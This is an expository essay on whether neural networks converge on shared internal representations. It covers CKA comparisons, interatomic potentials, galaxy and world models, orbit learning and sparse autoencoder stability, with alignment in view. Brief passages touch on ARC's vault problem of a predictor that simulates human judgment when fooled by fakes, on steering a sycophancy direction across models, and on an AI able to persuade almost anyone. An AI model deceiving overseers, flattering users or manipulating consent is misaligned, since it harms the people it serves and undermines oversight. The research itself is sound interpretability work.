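Even perfect agreement between two networks wouldn't establish what their activity represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, base this objection on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor described. Suppose some activity in a network occurs whenever the network gets a picture of a dog, and occasionally when it gets a picture of a horse in bad light. The activity might represent dogs, with an occasional mistake, or it might represent "dog, or horse in bad light", with no mistakes. The correlation between pictures and activity is the same in both cases.

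Comparing two networks doesn't remove the ambiguity, because both might respond in the same way to the same horses. Two predictors for ARC's vault, for example, could agree on every video while both track only whether it shows a diamond.

Some philosophers respond that what a state represents depends on its function. On this view, if the rest of the system uses the activity to do something that works only with dogs, then the activity represents dogs, and it is an error when a horse triggers it. Landau and Keren accept that a network could acquire such functions through learning, without an evolutionary history. They recommend studying how later parts of a network use the activity of earlier parts, and similarity scores don't measure that use.

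In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for signs of this difference between having information and using it. They gave 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models seem to encode questions similarly but differ much more in how they produce answers.

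Usama and Chang found that, overall, networks agreed more on questions that few models answered correctly (average CKA 0.897) than on questions that most did (0.830). This is the opposite of what we would expect if networks agree because they represent reality accurately. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, perhaps because there are only a few correct ways to do arithmetic. The CKA scores are not corrected for width, but the nearest-neighbour scores showed the same overall pattern.

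Usama and Chang also tested whether models share information about whether an answer will be correct, and whether they use it. A classifier trained on one model predicted whether another model's answers were correct with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant activity changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers. They conclude that models share this information but make little use of it. But the evidence for sharing is weak, so the models may have had little shared information to use.

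Activity that matches perfectly in two networks might still have no effect on what either network does. This matters for any plan that builds a goal around a concept inside an AI.

### The world, human data or architecture

When networks agree, they might do so for at least three reasons. The world might have structure that any capable learner would find. The networks might have learned from data that reflects the same human interests. Or networks with similar architectures might group inputs in similar ways, whatever data they learn from.

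Usama and Chang provide the strongest evidence that architecture matters. They compared language models before training, when their connections were still random, and found an average CKA of 0.864. After training, the same comparison gave 0.612. They infer that much of the similarity comes from architecture and that learning makes models less similar.

Width could account for some of the 0.864. With 800 questions and 4,096 numbers per question, two networks that produced pure noise would have an expected CKA of about 0.84. But width doesn't explain why the nearest-neighbour score was also higher before training (0.592) than after (0.435), when chance would give less than 0.01. Untrained models probably agree because they were all given the same questions. Even random connections tend to turn similar strings of words into similar activity, so two untrained models can agree on which questions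 have similar wording or length.

The result is a good reason to doubt that high similarity between language models is evidence of shared knowledge. Learning may still contribute to the similarity, because trained models could be similar in different ways from untrained ones. For instance, two untrained models might both group questions by length, while two trained models might both group them by subject.

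Architecture is a much weaker explanation for the agreement between image networks and language networks. A photograph and its caption are different kinds of data, so there is little reason to expect untrained networks to group them alike. Yet all 204 pairs of trained networks in You and colleagues' study agreed more than chance would explain. Bangachev and colleagues' results also point to learning. They compared how language models and text-embedding models represent common English words, and found more agreement about the more frequent ones. The disagreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have about ten times the disagreement. One would expect this if each network were estimating the word's meaning from a limited sample. Architecture alone wouldn't produce this pattern, because an untrained network has no information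 about which words are common.

Huh and colleagues made one comparison without using a network for the images. They counted how often pairs of colours appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and placed colours that often appear together close to each other. They also arranged 20 colours by how similarly language networks represent their names. The two arrangements were roughly the same, and both resembled the way people perceive colour. A shared architecture can't explain this similarity, because they made the first arrangement without a network.

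These results make it likely that some of what networks have in common is learned from their data. The results don't show whether the data reflects the structure of the world or the interests of the people who produced it. Cameras record light in three colour bands chosen to suit human eyes, and people decide what to photograph and which colours to name.

The critics who questioned the gas example think human data explains most of the convergence. People photograph cars and write about them, so both image and language networks learn about cars. Nearly all the data comes from human-scale things that somebody thought worth recording. The critics compare the result to a basin of attraction, a region from which everything ends up in the same place. Networks trained on human data might all end up in one basin, and networks trained on simulations of quantum mechanics or of galaxies in others.

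Usama and Chang cite experiments by Li and colleagues (2025) as evidence that overlap in data and tasks makes networks similar. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and performance, which could bias networks towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

A defender of the Platonic view could reply that adding more kinds of data would bring the basins together. The critics answer that even all existing datasets together would contain only what human instruments have measured. That is true, but it doesn't show that other instruments would reveal incompatible concepts. Radio telescopes, for instance, mostly revealed objects that fit existing physics.

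The explanation based on the world and the one based on human data also overlap. People have a word for cars partly because a car's parts move together and stay together, whoever is watching. Human interests help explain why there are many more photographs of cars than of gravel, but not why a car's wheels and doors move together. The two explanations make clearly different predictions only for networks that learn from something other than human data.

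If networks agree because they were trained on human data, that is good news for an alignment plan in the short term. An AI that learns mainly from what people write and photograph would tend to learn human concepts, even if those concepts aren't objectively special and nature has no lowest level. But this tendency would weaken if later systems learned mostly from their own experiments, while structure in the world would still shape what they learned. Photographs and captions can't show whether human data or structure in the world explains the agreement, because people choose what to photograph and how to describe it. Measurements of molecules and materials would be a better test, since much less of their content depends on what people find interesting in everyday life.

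## Whether networks trained on scientific data agree

Critics who attribute convergence to human data expect networks trained on molecules and networks trained on galaxies to form separate clusters of concepts. The same separation would be likely if laws are local. If a single structure underlies both domains, the networks' concepts should instead become more similar as the networks improve.

Neither result would show whether nature has a lowest level. Even if everything consists of quarks and electrons, representing them would do little to help a network predict how galaxies develop, so separate clusters would be unsurprising in a world with a lowest level. Networks could also converge in a world without one, if the data they learned from contained the same regularities.

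The prediction is hard to test because researchers can compare two networks only on inputs that both accept. A network that takes the positions of atoms can't process a picture of a galaxy. Existing studies therefore compare networks within a domain, or test networks on a kind of thing they weren't trained on.

### Fifty-nine models of matter

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 networks. Many were *interatomic potentials*, which take the positions of atoms and predict the energy of the arrangement and the forces on each atom. Some took protein sequences or structures, others took molecules written as text (such as CCO for ethanol), and others were general language models.

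The structures came from two collections of molecules, two of inorganic materials and one of proteins, with 50,000 from each. Edamadaka and colleagues used four measures:

- A local version of CKA, which counts only pairs of structures that are near neighbours in both networks.
- Distance correlation, which tests whether structures that are far apart in one network are also far apart in the other.
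- Intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which a network's vectors vary.
- Information imbalance, which tests how well the nearest neighbours in one network predict those in another. It can differ between the two directions, so it can show that one network has information the other lacks.

Networks that read molecules as text agreed noticeably with networks that used three-dimensional positions. Their scores were well below those between two networks of the same kind, but higher than the best scores between language and image networks. They agreed partly because the text specifies which atoms are bonded to which, and the molecules in this collection are small and close to their resting shapes, so the bonds nearly determine the positions. General language models also showed some agreement when they received the text, but barely more than noise when they received a list of coordinates.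 For proteins, sequence and structure networks agreed nearly twice as much as the best pairs of text and position networks did for small molecules.

Networks with very different designs also had similar intrinsic dimensions:

| Collection | Contents | Typical intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| QM9 | Small molecules near their resting shapes | 5 |
| sAlex | Inorganic materials at equilibrium | 8 |
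| OMat24 | Inorganic materials, many far from equilibrium | 10 |
| OMol25 | Larger and more varied molecules | 10 |

Having the same intrinsic dimension is weak evidence that two networks share concepts. A network that recorded a car's colour and length would have the same intrinsic dimension as one that recorded its make and the direction it faces.

The best evidence of convergence is that the more accurately a network predicted the energies of materials, the more its representations resembled those of the most accurate network, UMA Medium. Edamadaka and colleagues measured each network's error on 1,000 materials from OMat24, after subtracting the part of the energy that depends only on how many atoms of each element are present.

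Shared training data could cause some of this trend. UMA Medium was trained on OMat24, so other networks trained on OMat24 might be both more accurate on these materials and more similar to UMA, regardless of the structure of matter. But the trend also appeared as networks with the same design and training data grew larger, which shared data doesn't explain.

Among the networks tested on small molecules, MACE-OFF was an exception. It was very accurate, but its representations were unlike those of the other accurate networks. The most accurate was a version of a network called Orb V3. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that MACE-OFF's solution works only for molecules of this kind, and they point out that Orb V3 does much better than it on a more varied chemical test. That explanation is reasonable, but a pluralist like Dupré would expect some accurate networks to have unusual concepts, and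 a researcher who always counted them as failures could never find evidence for pluralism.

### When agreement means missing information

Training data affected the networks' representations of familiar materials more than network design did. For example, eSEN networks trained on the OMat24 dataset were more similar to a network of another design trained on OMat24 than to eSEN networks trained on a different dataset. The less accurate networks differed from one another in many ways.

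On the large molecules of OMol25, which most of the materials networks had not been trained on, the pattern reversed, and networks with the same design resembled each other most. Nearly all of them predicted energies badly, yet they contained almost the same information by the information imbalance measure. To calculate this measure, one takes each structure's nearest neighbour in one network, finds where that neighbour ranks among the structure's neighbours in the other network, averages these ranks, and divides by half the number of structures. With 50,000 structures, an average rank of 500 gives a score of 0.02, while an average rank of 25,000 gives a score of 1, which means that the first network provides no information about the second.

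Low scores in both directions can mean that two networks are missing the same information. Two networks that represented only the number of atoms in each molecule would agree perfectly but predict energies poorly. Similarity therefore has to be interpreted alongside accuracy.

This explains how Edamadaka and colleagues can write, without contradiction, that networks are learning "a common underlying representation of physical reality" and that today's models "do not yet encode truly universal structure". The first claim extrapolates from the trend that better networks become more alike on familiar structures, while the second describes how current networks represent unfamiliar ones. The trend doesn't establish whether better networks would converge on one representation of all matter, or on one for crystals and another for large molecules.

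### Sharing a property without sharing everything

*Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Chorna, Tisi and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test and found less agreement. It measured how well a linear formula could reconstruct one network's whole vector for an atom from another's. An error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an error of 1 means the formula recovers essentially nothing. Among four networks with different designs and training data, the average error was 0.66, which means the formula missed roughly 44% of the variation (0.66 squared). Using a separate formula for each small neighbourhood of atoms lowered the error to 0.37, or about 14% of the variation.

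Networks with the same design trained on different datasets had an average error of only 0.31. This suggests that design matters more than Edamadaka and colleagues' results imply, although the four networks in the main comparison differed in both design and data.

Chorna and colleagues didn't find the large errors surprising. A network could in principle store the energy as one number in its vector and fill the rest with unrelated facts about the atoms, and training would do little to prevent this.

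Two networks could then represent the same physical quantity even if most of their activity differed. Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, found something close to this in two interatomic potentials, ORB-v3 and UMA-S. They fitted a linear formula that predicted a property of crystals from one network's vectors. They then fitted a linear translation between the networks, and the original formula worked nearly as well on the other network's translated vectors. Yet the two networks placed different atoms close together in their vector spaces. They also cite Li and Walsh (2026), who compared seven such networks and found that they organised chemistry similarly overall but differed in local neighbourhoods.

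This is encouraging for alignment plans, which need to translate only particular concepts, not everything in a network. But here researchers already knew which property they wanted and had thousands of labelled crystals to learn the formula from.

### Photographs and galaxies

A better test of whether concepts separate by scale is to take networks trained on everyday objects and give them something enormously larger. Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Platonic Universe*, did this with galaxies. They tested eleven families of networks, only two of which had trained mainly on astronomical data, using images from three surveys and spectra from a fourth. (A spectrum records how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength.)

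Larger networks generally contained more information about a galaxy's mass, its rate of star formation, and its redshift, which indicates its distance. A network trained on galaxy images did no better than this trend would predict. This counts against the idea that networks learn entirely separate concepts from everyday photographs and galaxy images.

Networks that contained more of this information also agreed more about which galaxies were neighbours, even when one network received images and the other spectra. In 21 pairs of networks, Borrell and colleagues removed from the networks' vectors the directions that predicted the three physical properties. This reduced agreement in every pair, while removing random directions did not. So at least some of the agreement reflects these physical properties, or something closely correlated with them, such as colour.

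Borrell and colleagues found no matching trend for global similarity. This resembles the result that Gröger and colleagues reported for images and text, which is now in dispute. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting the highest score over many pairs of layers can remove a global trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85, but comparisons at fixed layers still showed a positive trend. Borrell and colleagues used only one layer from each network, so this explanation doesn't apply to their result.

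DINOv3, a family of image networks, was an exception to the local trend. Its smaller networks were trained to imitate one large network. The larger imitators generally resembled that network more and the other families less, though they recovered the physics about as well as the smaller imitators or better. What a network learns to imitate can therefore matter more than its size in determining which other networks it resembles.

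The astronomical data also reflects human choices. Borrell and colleagues converted the telescope measurements into three-colour pictures because most of the networks had learned from ordinary photographs. In every network, the direction that predicted mass pointed partly the same way as the one that predicted redshift, mainly because telescopes can detect very distant galaxies only if they are bright, which usually means massive. Observers with more sensitive telescopes would find a weaker association between mass and redshift.

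### Predicting what happens next

A *world model* is a network that predicts how a scene will change, often in response to an action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, asked whether learning to predict the same changes makes networks more alike. They built world models for five simulated tasks, including steering through a maze, pushing an object and moving a rope. In each model, a fixed image network turned pictures into vectors, and a predictor learned how those vectors would change.

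The image networks were all transformers, but they had learned from photographs in different ways. One kind learned without labels, another matched pictures to captions, and a third filled in missing parts of pictures. In most tasks, their predictors grew more similar to a reference predictor, chosen for its good performance, over the first ten passes through the training data. This similarity usually fell when the vectors first entered the predictors and often rose again with training, so it wasn't simply left over from the image networks.

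A fourth image network, ResNet, used an older design, and its predictor was less similar to the others. Its poor performance in most tasks might explain the difference. But it was still the least similar in the maze, where it reached the goal in 76% of attempts, slightly more often than some of the transformer versions. The broad pattern held when training continued beyond ten passes, but similarity didn't rise steadily.

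Li and colleagues then tested whether one network can use another's activity by joining the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and training only small networks to translate between them. One combination succeeded in 90% of attempts in the maze and 62% in a harder task with a wall, where the two original predictors had succeeded in 90% and 86%. Another combination succeeded in 72% of attempts in the maze and none in the wall task. So these networks share some usable information, but how much depends on the task and on which network comes first.

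Like the Ising model, these simulated worlds have a lowest level, but that didn't guarantee the networks would agree. Li and colleagues say their results don't prove that the networks recovered objective physical laws.

### One law, several descriptions

Networks can also make excellent predictions without finding the law that produced their data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. In each, a planet and its sun attracted each other according to Newton's law, with a force proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

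Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a short formula that fitted its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so it didn't depend on distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law in every sample.

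They found a related pattern in the board game Othello, using networks trained on lists of moves. When used to reconstruct the board, a network often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. It had kept the distinctions that mattered for predicting the next move and lost others.

A follow-up study, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), traced much of the orbit failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own random starting vector, so the network had to learn from scratch that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds in its representation. Without accurate distances, the network couldn't work out a force that depends on them.

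Liu and colleagues instead gave networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The quantities the networks represented depended on how many past positions they could use. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity a linear formula could predict from a network's activity.

| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
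|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 99.8% | about 90% |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. With two, it seems to calculate the force, as Newton would have. The version with 100 positions made better long-range predictions, because errors in individual positions have less effect on an ellipse fitted to many points.

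These descriptions are easier to translate into each other than the table suggests. Every sun in this second experiment had the same mass, so a planet's position alone determined its acceleration. The network with 100 positions therefore had enough information to calculate the force, even though a linear formula couldn't fully recover it. Two successive positions also give a planet's approximate velocity, and its position and velocity determine the ellipse. So if Alice thought in ellipses and Bob in forces, each could work out the other's quantities.

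If someone added a second heavy planet, the orbits would no longer be exact ellipses, but Newton's law would still apply. A goal stated in terms of ellipses would then need revision, even though it had translated perfectly before.

### A patchwork in the network or in nature

All the data in the orbit experiment came from one law, so the five formulas must be a product of the training and the test. This shows that a network can contain a patchwork of rules even when its world doesn't. Finding a network that uses different rules in different domains is therefore not enough to infer, as a follower of Cartwright might, that nature does the same.

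How much a network's representations vary between collections of training data also depends on how engineers design it. Chorna and colleagues compared two networks, each trained on several collections of molecules and materials. DPA-3.1 represented atoms fairly consistently whichever collection it was set up for. UMA, which activates a different mixture of its components for each collection, represented them much less consistently.

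A unified network would be equally poor evidence that nature is unified. Most of the interatomic potentials were trained on energies calculated with *density functional theory*, an approximate way of working out how electrons behave. The calculations usually treat a molecule as alone in a vacuum, or a crystal as a pattern that repeats forever. Cartwright would expect a single law to work in shielded arrangements like these. The training data don't include unshielded cases, such as a banknote blowing across a square in Vienna.

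Networks trained on calculated values also learn the errors of the method used to calculate them. A common version of density functional theory underestimates a material's band gap, the energy needed to free an electron to carry a current, by roughly 30 to 50%. Stepurko and Laulainen note that their formulas reproduce this error because they were learned from values calculated this way. Two networks could therefore agree closely about band gaps and both be wrong. Protein collections contain real measurements, but only of proteins that researchers chose to study and managed to measure.

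The evidence for a patchwork in nature would be stronger if networks with different designs, trained on plenty of varied data, all changed their rules at the same boundaries. It would be stronger still if experiments had independently found a change there, such as the point where smooth flow in a pipe becomes turbulent. Even then, the boundaries would show where each description stops working, and the fluid on both sides could still consist of the same molecules.

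## Whether a network has basic concepts to read off

Most comparisons between networks measure all of their activity at once, but to build a goal around the concept of a person, researchers have to find that particular concept. They therefore need a way to divide the activity into meaningful parts. If every method divides it differently, it may be unclear what the goal should refer to.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed that neural networks do have fundamental units, which they called features. They also proposed the *universality hypothesis*, that similar features form in different models trained on different tasks. Their main example was a family of neurons that respond to curves at particular angles, which they found in four image networks with different designs. They called this evidence anecdotal. If the hypothesis were true in its strongest form, researchers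 could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for the same entries in every new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to study each important model separately.

Single neurons are poor candidates for features. In the image network InceptionV1, one neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The network also spreads its car detector over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this *superposition*. It lets a network store more features than it has neurons, and it causes little confusion as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

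### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that researchers train to undo this mixing. The small language model GPT-2, for example, represents each word or piece of a word by 768 numbers at each layer. The method then works as follows:

1. Run a large amount of text through GPT-2 and record the 768 numbers, x, for each piece of text at one layer.
2. Use an encoder to turn x into a much longer list, f = σ(W₁x + b₁), with perhaps 16,384 entries. The function σ sets nearly all of them to zero.
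3. Use a decoder to rebuild x from the few entries that remain: x̂ = W₂f + b₂. Each entry has its own direction, a list of 768 numbers, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to the entries.
4. Adjust the encoder and decoder to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f) as small as possible. The first term is the rebuilding error and S(f) is a penalty for using many entries. Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest entries.

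The full set of directions is the *dictionary*. Researchers treat each entry as a feature and work out what it stands for from the text that activates it most.

Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and the features depend on that choice. A larger dictionary can have several features where a smaller one has only one, which is called *feature splitting*. In one case, a small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had one feature for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes readable text.

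### Is there a complete list of smallest features?

Splitting would be harmless if it eventually stopped. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a *canonical* set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose features can't be divided further.

To test for completeness, the researchers trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. They compared features' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If a feature's similarity to everything in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, adding it usually reduced the reconstruction error, so it carried new information. Adding a feature with a closer match usually increased the error, because the dictionary then counted the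 same information twice. The 1,536-feature dictionary had 657 features with no close match in the 768-feature one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Each further doubling they examined, up to 12,288, added more new features.

To test whether features divide further, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, though, so the features weren't simply sums of these parts.

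The autoencoder's sparsity penalty explains some of this. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features uses two for a blue square, one for "blue" and one for "square". A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so it uses only one at a time. The penalty favours the larger dictionary, even if the network itself handles colour and shape separately. A bigger dictionary can therefore be a worse match for the parts the network uses.

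Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose the sparse autoencoder (SAE) size that suits their task. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines a unit as atomic if a given kind of explanation doesn't divide it further, so what counts as atomic depends on a similar choice. Maxwell's definition of a particle also depended on such a choice, yet astronomers still agree about where the planets are.

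### Changing only the random seed

A more worrying result is that sparse autoencoders don't find a unique set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed, which sets the random numbers that training starts from. They matched the features one to one and counted a matched pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a similarity of at least 0.7. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so chance matches are very unlikely.

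Autoencoders trained on the small language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, while those trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features made sense, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

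Later results are less discouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared in the other 95, this time comparing only decoder directions. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing the stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features often responded to fragments of words.

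They then repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The stable features almost disappeared, yet automatically written explanations of the remaining features could still score well. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that a feature is real. Across hundreds of autoencoders, Zhang and Wang found that the features contributing most to the total activity were harder to interpret than others and more likely to be near-duplicates.

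Some unstable features may be different descriptions of the same thing. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show that a language model arranges the days of the week in a ring, and that temperatures and colours also lie on smooth curves or surfaces. Suppose a ring lies flat in a plane, and one autoencoder describes it with three directions 120 degrees apart, so that adding positive amounts of two neighbouring directions can reach any point on the ring. Another autoencoder might use three directions rotated by 60 degrees, which work equally well. The closest pairs have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so a test with a threshold of 0.7 would match none of the directions, although both autoencoders have found the same ring.

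Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features of one run, taken together, covered nearly the same region of the space as those of another. They also built artificial data in which 20 of the true features lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost always. This doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that the problem is general, since a dictionary can fit a network's activity well without determining which features are active.

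Better methods also reduce the disagreement between seeds. An ordinary encoder estimates all the entries in one quick step, but Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, searched for the best few entries for each input separately. The average similarity between matched directions in different runs was 0.84, 17.6% higher than the average for six standard methods. So some of the disagreement came from the encoder and not from the networks, at least in the four small models they tested.

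However, their method split concepts more. A feature for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponded to six in a larger one, for things like fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Two standard methods kept almost the same single feature at both sizes. A method can thus be more stable across seeds but less stable across dictionary sizes, so a researcher who wants to locate a concept has to check both.

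### Features shared between models

Researchers can also train one autoencoder on several models. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with three image networks that had been trained in different ways. Each network had its own encoder and decoder, but the features encoded from any one network's activity had to let the decoders reconstruct the activity of all three. Of 6,144 features, more than 1,000 were active about equally often in each network. Others were active mainly in one. For instance, only DINOv2 had features for lines that converge in the distance.

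This training rewards shared features, so finding them isn't surprising. A tougher check looked for the same features in autoencoders trained on each network alone and found between 23% and 38% of them, even with a looser threshold of 0.5. Seed dependence would lower this figure, so the networks probably share more than it suggests.

A *crosscoder* applies the same idea to pairs of models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used one to compare the language models Llama and Qwen. They started with a direction in Llama's activity that makes its answers sycophantic, which they had found without the crosscoder. They then combined Qwen's versions of the shared features closest to that direction into a new direction. Adding it to Qwen's activity made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because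 the translated concept changed Qwen's behavior.

They also found features that seemed to exist in only one model. One in Qwen controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and one in Llama controlled claims of American superiority. Differences like these matter more to an alignment plan than differences in features for curves or fur.

The overall overlap between two models is hard to measure because the result depends on the training objective. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that the standard objective overestimates shared structure when the models' activity differs a lot. Jiralerspong and Bricken corrected for this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model, but they chose how much to reserve. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that these methods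 match concepts only by their position in the dictionary, while each model keeps its own version of each concept. That seems acceptable for translation, since an English–French dictionary also leaves each language with its own words.

### The same picture from different parts

A concept could also be missing from a network that behaves perfectly. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other in the usual way to copy the first one's output.

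Adjusting one connection in the original could open the skull's mouth, and adjusting another could make it wink, while adjusting any connection in the copy just distorted the picture. The skull is nearly symmetrical, and the original used much of the same machinery for both sides, whereas the copy seemed to build each side separately. The contrast remained when Kumar and colleagues changed many connections at once in random combinations, which counts against the possibility that the copy contains the same features in a different mixture.

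They suspect that large models have similar problems. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but repeatedly answered ten for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. It apparently had no single procedure for adding. But the skull is weak evidence about large models, because each skull network has to produce only one picture, while a model that answers questions about millions of subjects benefits much more from reusing what it has learned. The skull does show that a model that copied human judgments about who counts as a person wouldn't necessarily contain a single concept of a person.

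### What it would take to locate a concept

The lack of a smallest feature in GPT-2 doesn't suggest that nature has no lowest level. GPT-2's features split even though the network has smallest parts, its neurons and connections. The splitting depends on how the network arranges its activity and on which autoencoder divides it.

Researchers also don't need a smallest feature to locate a larger concept. Six retriever features could jointly identify retrievers, and two sets of directions can describe one ring of weekdays. A concept is a reasonable target if it can be recovered whatever the dictionary's size and seed. Testing this would require several things:

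- Labelled examples that researchers choose before they look at any features. These should include cases where the concept and its usual signs come apart, such as real diamonds and good fakes.
- Many autoencoders at each of several sizes. If a concept appears in all of 10 runs, we can be 95% confident only that it would appear in at least 74% of runs. Raising that to 95% of runs takes 59 successes in a row.
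- A comparison of small groups of features, by which inputs they pick out and which region they cover. The groups have to stay small, because a large enough group can fit almost any set of labels.
- The same procedure on an untrained network, where it should do much worse.
- An intervention that changes the activity and alters the model's behaviour in the way the concept predicts.

None of these studies did all of this for a concept like health or fairness. With five dictionary sizes, the stricter standard would require 295 autoencoders, which is feasible for GPT-2 but would take a lot of compute for a leading model. Labeling is a harder problem because, as in ARC's vault, people can't correctly label fakes that fool them. The test might therefore lead researchers to a human simulator instead of a direct translator. Researchers would also have to repeat the test as the AI learned, in case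 its ontology shifted.

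## Human values and the conditions that keep their concepts stable

If researchers did find a single, reliable representation of wellbeing in a network, it would match human wellbeing in situations like those the network had learned from, where the signs of wellbeing occur together in ordinary life. An AI that acted on the concept could change those situations.

Consent shows how this might happen. When patients consent to an operation, they usually say yes, understand what the surgeon will do, could refuse without penalty, and still think the decision was reasonable a month later. These signs go together partly because courts punish surgeons who skip the explanation, and partly because no surgeon can persuade nearly everyone to agree to anything. Consent therefore looks like a stabilised kind, much like a dog breed that stays distinct while breeders control mating. An AI that could get almost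 anyone to say yes would remove one of the stabilising mechanisms, the limit on persuasion.

Consent also depends on things that never happen. A yes counts as consent only if a no would have been safe, and a video of the conversation may not show whether it would have been. Similarly, *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* observes that how much someone enjoys a meal can depend on the dishes they passed up.

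Harm is much the same. Injury, pain and complaints usually come together because damaged tissue hurts and people in pain say so. But an anaesthetic can stop an injury from hurting, and a threat can keep people in pain from complaining.

### Kinds that change when people learn about them

In *Kinds of People* (2007), the philosopher Ian Hacking describes another way for concepts about people to become unstable. Experts classify some people, who learn about the classification and change how they act and think of themselves. The experts' description no longer fits, so they revise it, and the process starts again. Hacking calls this the *looping effect*, and a category that changes in this way is a *looping kind*.

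Hacking's main example in *Making Up People*, an essay for the London Review of Books, is multiple personality. A few psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, when a typical patient had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and therapists were trying to bring out more. Psychiatrists taught that sexual abuse in childhood caused the condition, and patients came up with memories of abuse. In 1986 Hacking wrote that there could never be bars for people with multiple personalities, as there were for gay people, but five years later he visited one. Psychiatrists have since renamed the condition, and patients no longer come in with separate characters, because nobody expects them to.

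An AI trained on medical records from 1955 would not have needed this concept, while one trained on records from 1985 would have, and each could have been right about its own period.

Looping can affect some parts of a concept more than others. Hacking thinks there were no multiple personalities in 1955, but that it would be absurd to deny that high-functioning autistic people existed in 1950, even though nobody yet lived or thought of themselves as one. Body mass index, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, is more stable still. People might eat less after learning that theirs is above 30, the World Health Organization's threshold for obesity, but the formula still measures the same thing.

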